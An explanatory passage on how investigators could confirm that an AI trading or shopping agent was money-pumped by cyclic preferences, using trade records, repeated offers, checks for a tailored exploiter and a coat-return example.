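A convincing case of a money pump would need a full record of the agent's trades, showing that it returned to the same holdings several times with less money while market prices and its owner's instructions stayed the same. Investigators would have to rule out false descriptions, technical faults and an owner who wanted variety. They could then make the same offers to the same model again to see whether it repeated the cycle, and test whether correcting the conflict in its preferences stopped the loss.

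Investigators could check for an active exploiter by comparing the offers the agent received with those made to other customers. An exploiter's offers would be tailored to the particular conflict in the agent's preferences, and would probably change if the agent's owner switched to a different model. The exploiter might also have made some cheap test offers first. If the agent had instead chosen its own trades from a public price list, the pump would have run without an exploiter.

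Brokers already have many of the records that such an investigation would need. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. A shopping agent's owner might find the evidence in the deliveries. If the agent had cyclic preferences among three coats, it might buy one, return it for a small fee to buy another, and keep going until the first coat arrived again.
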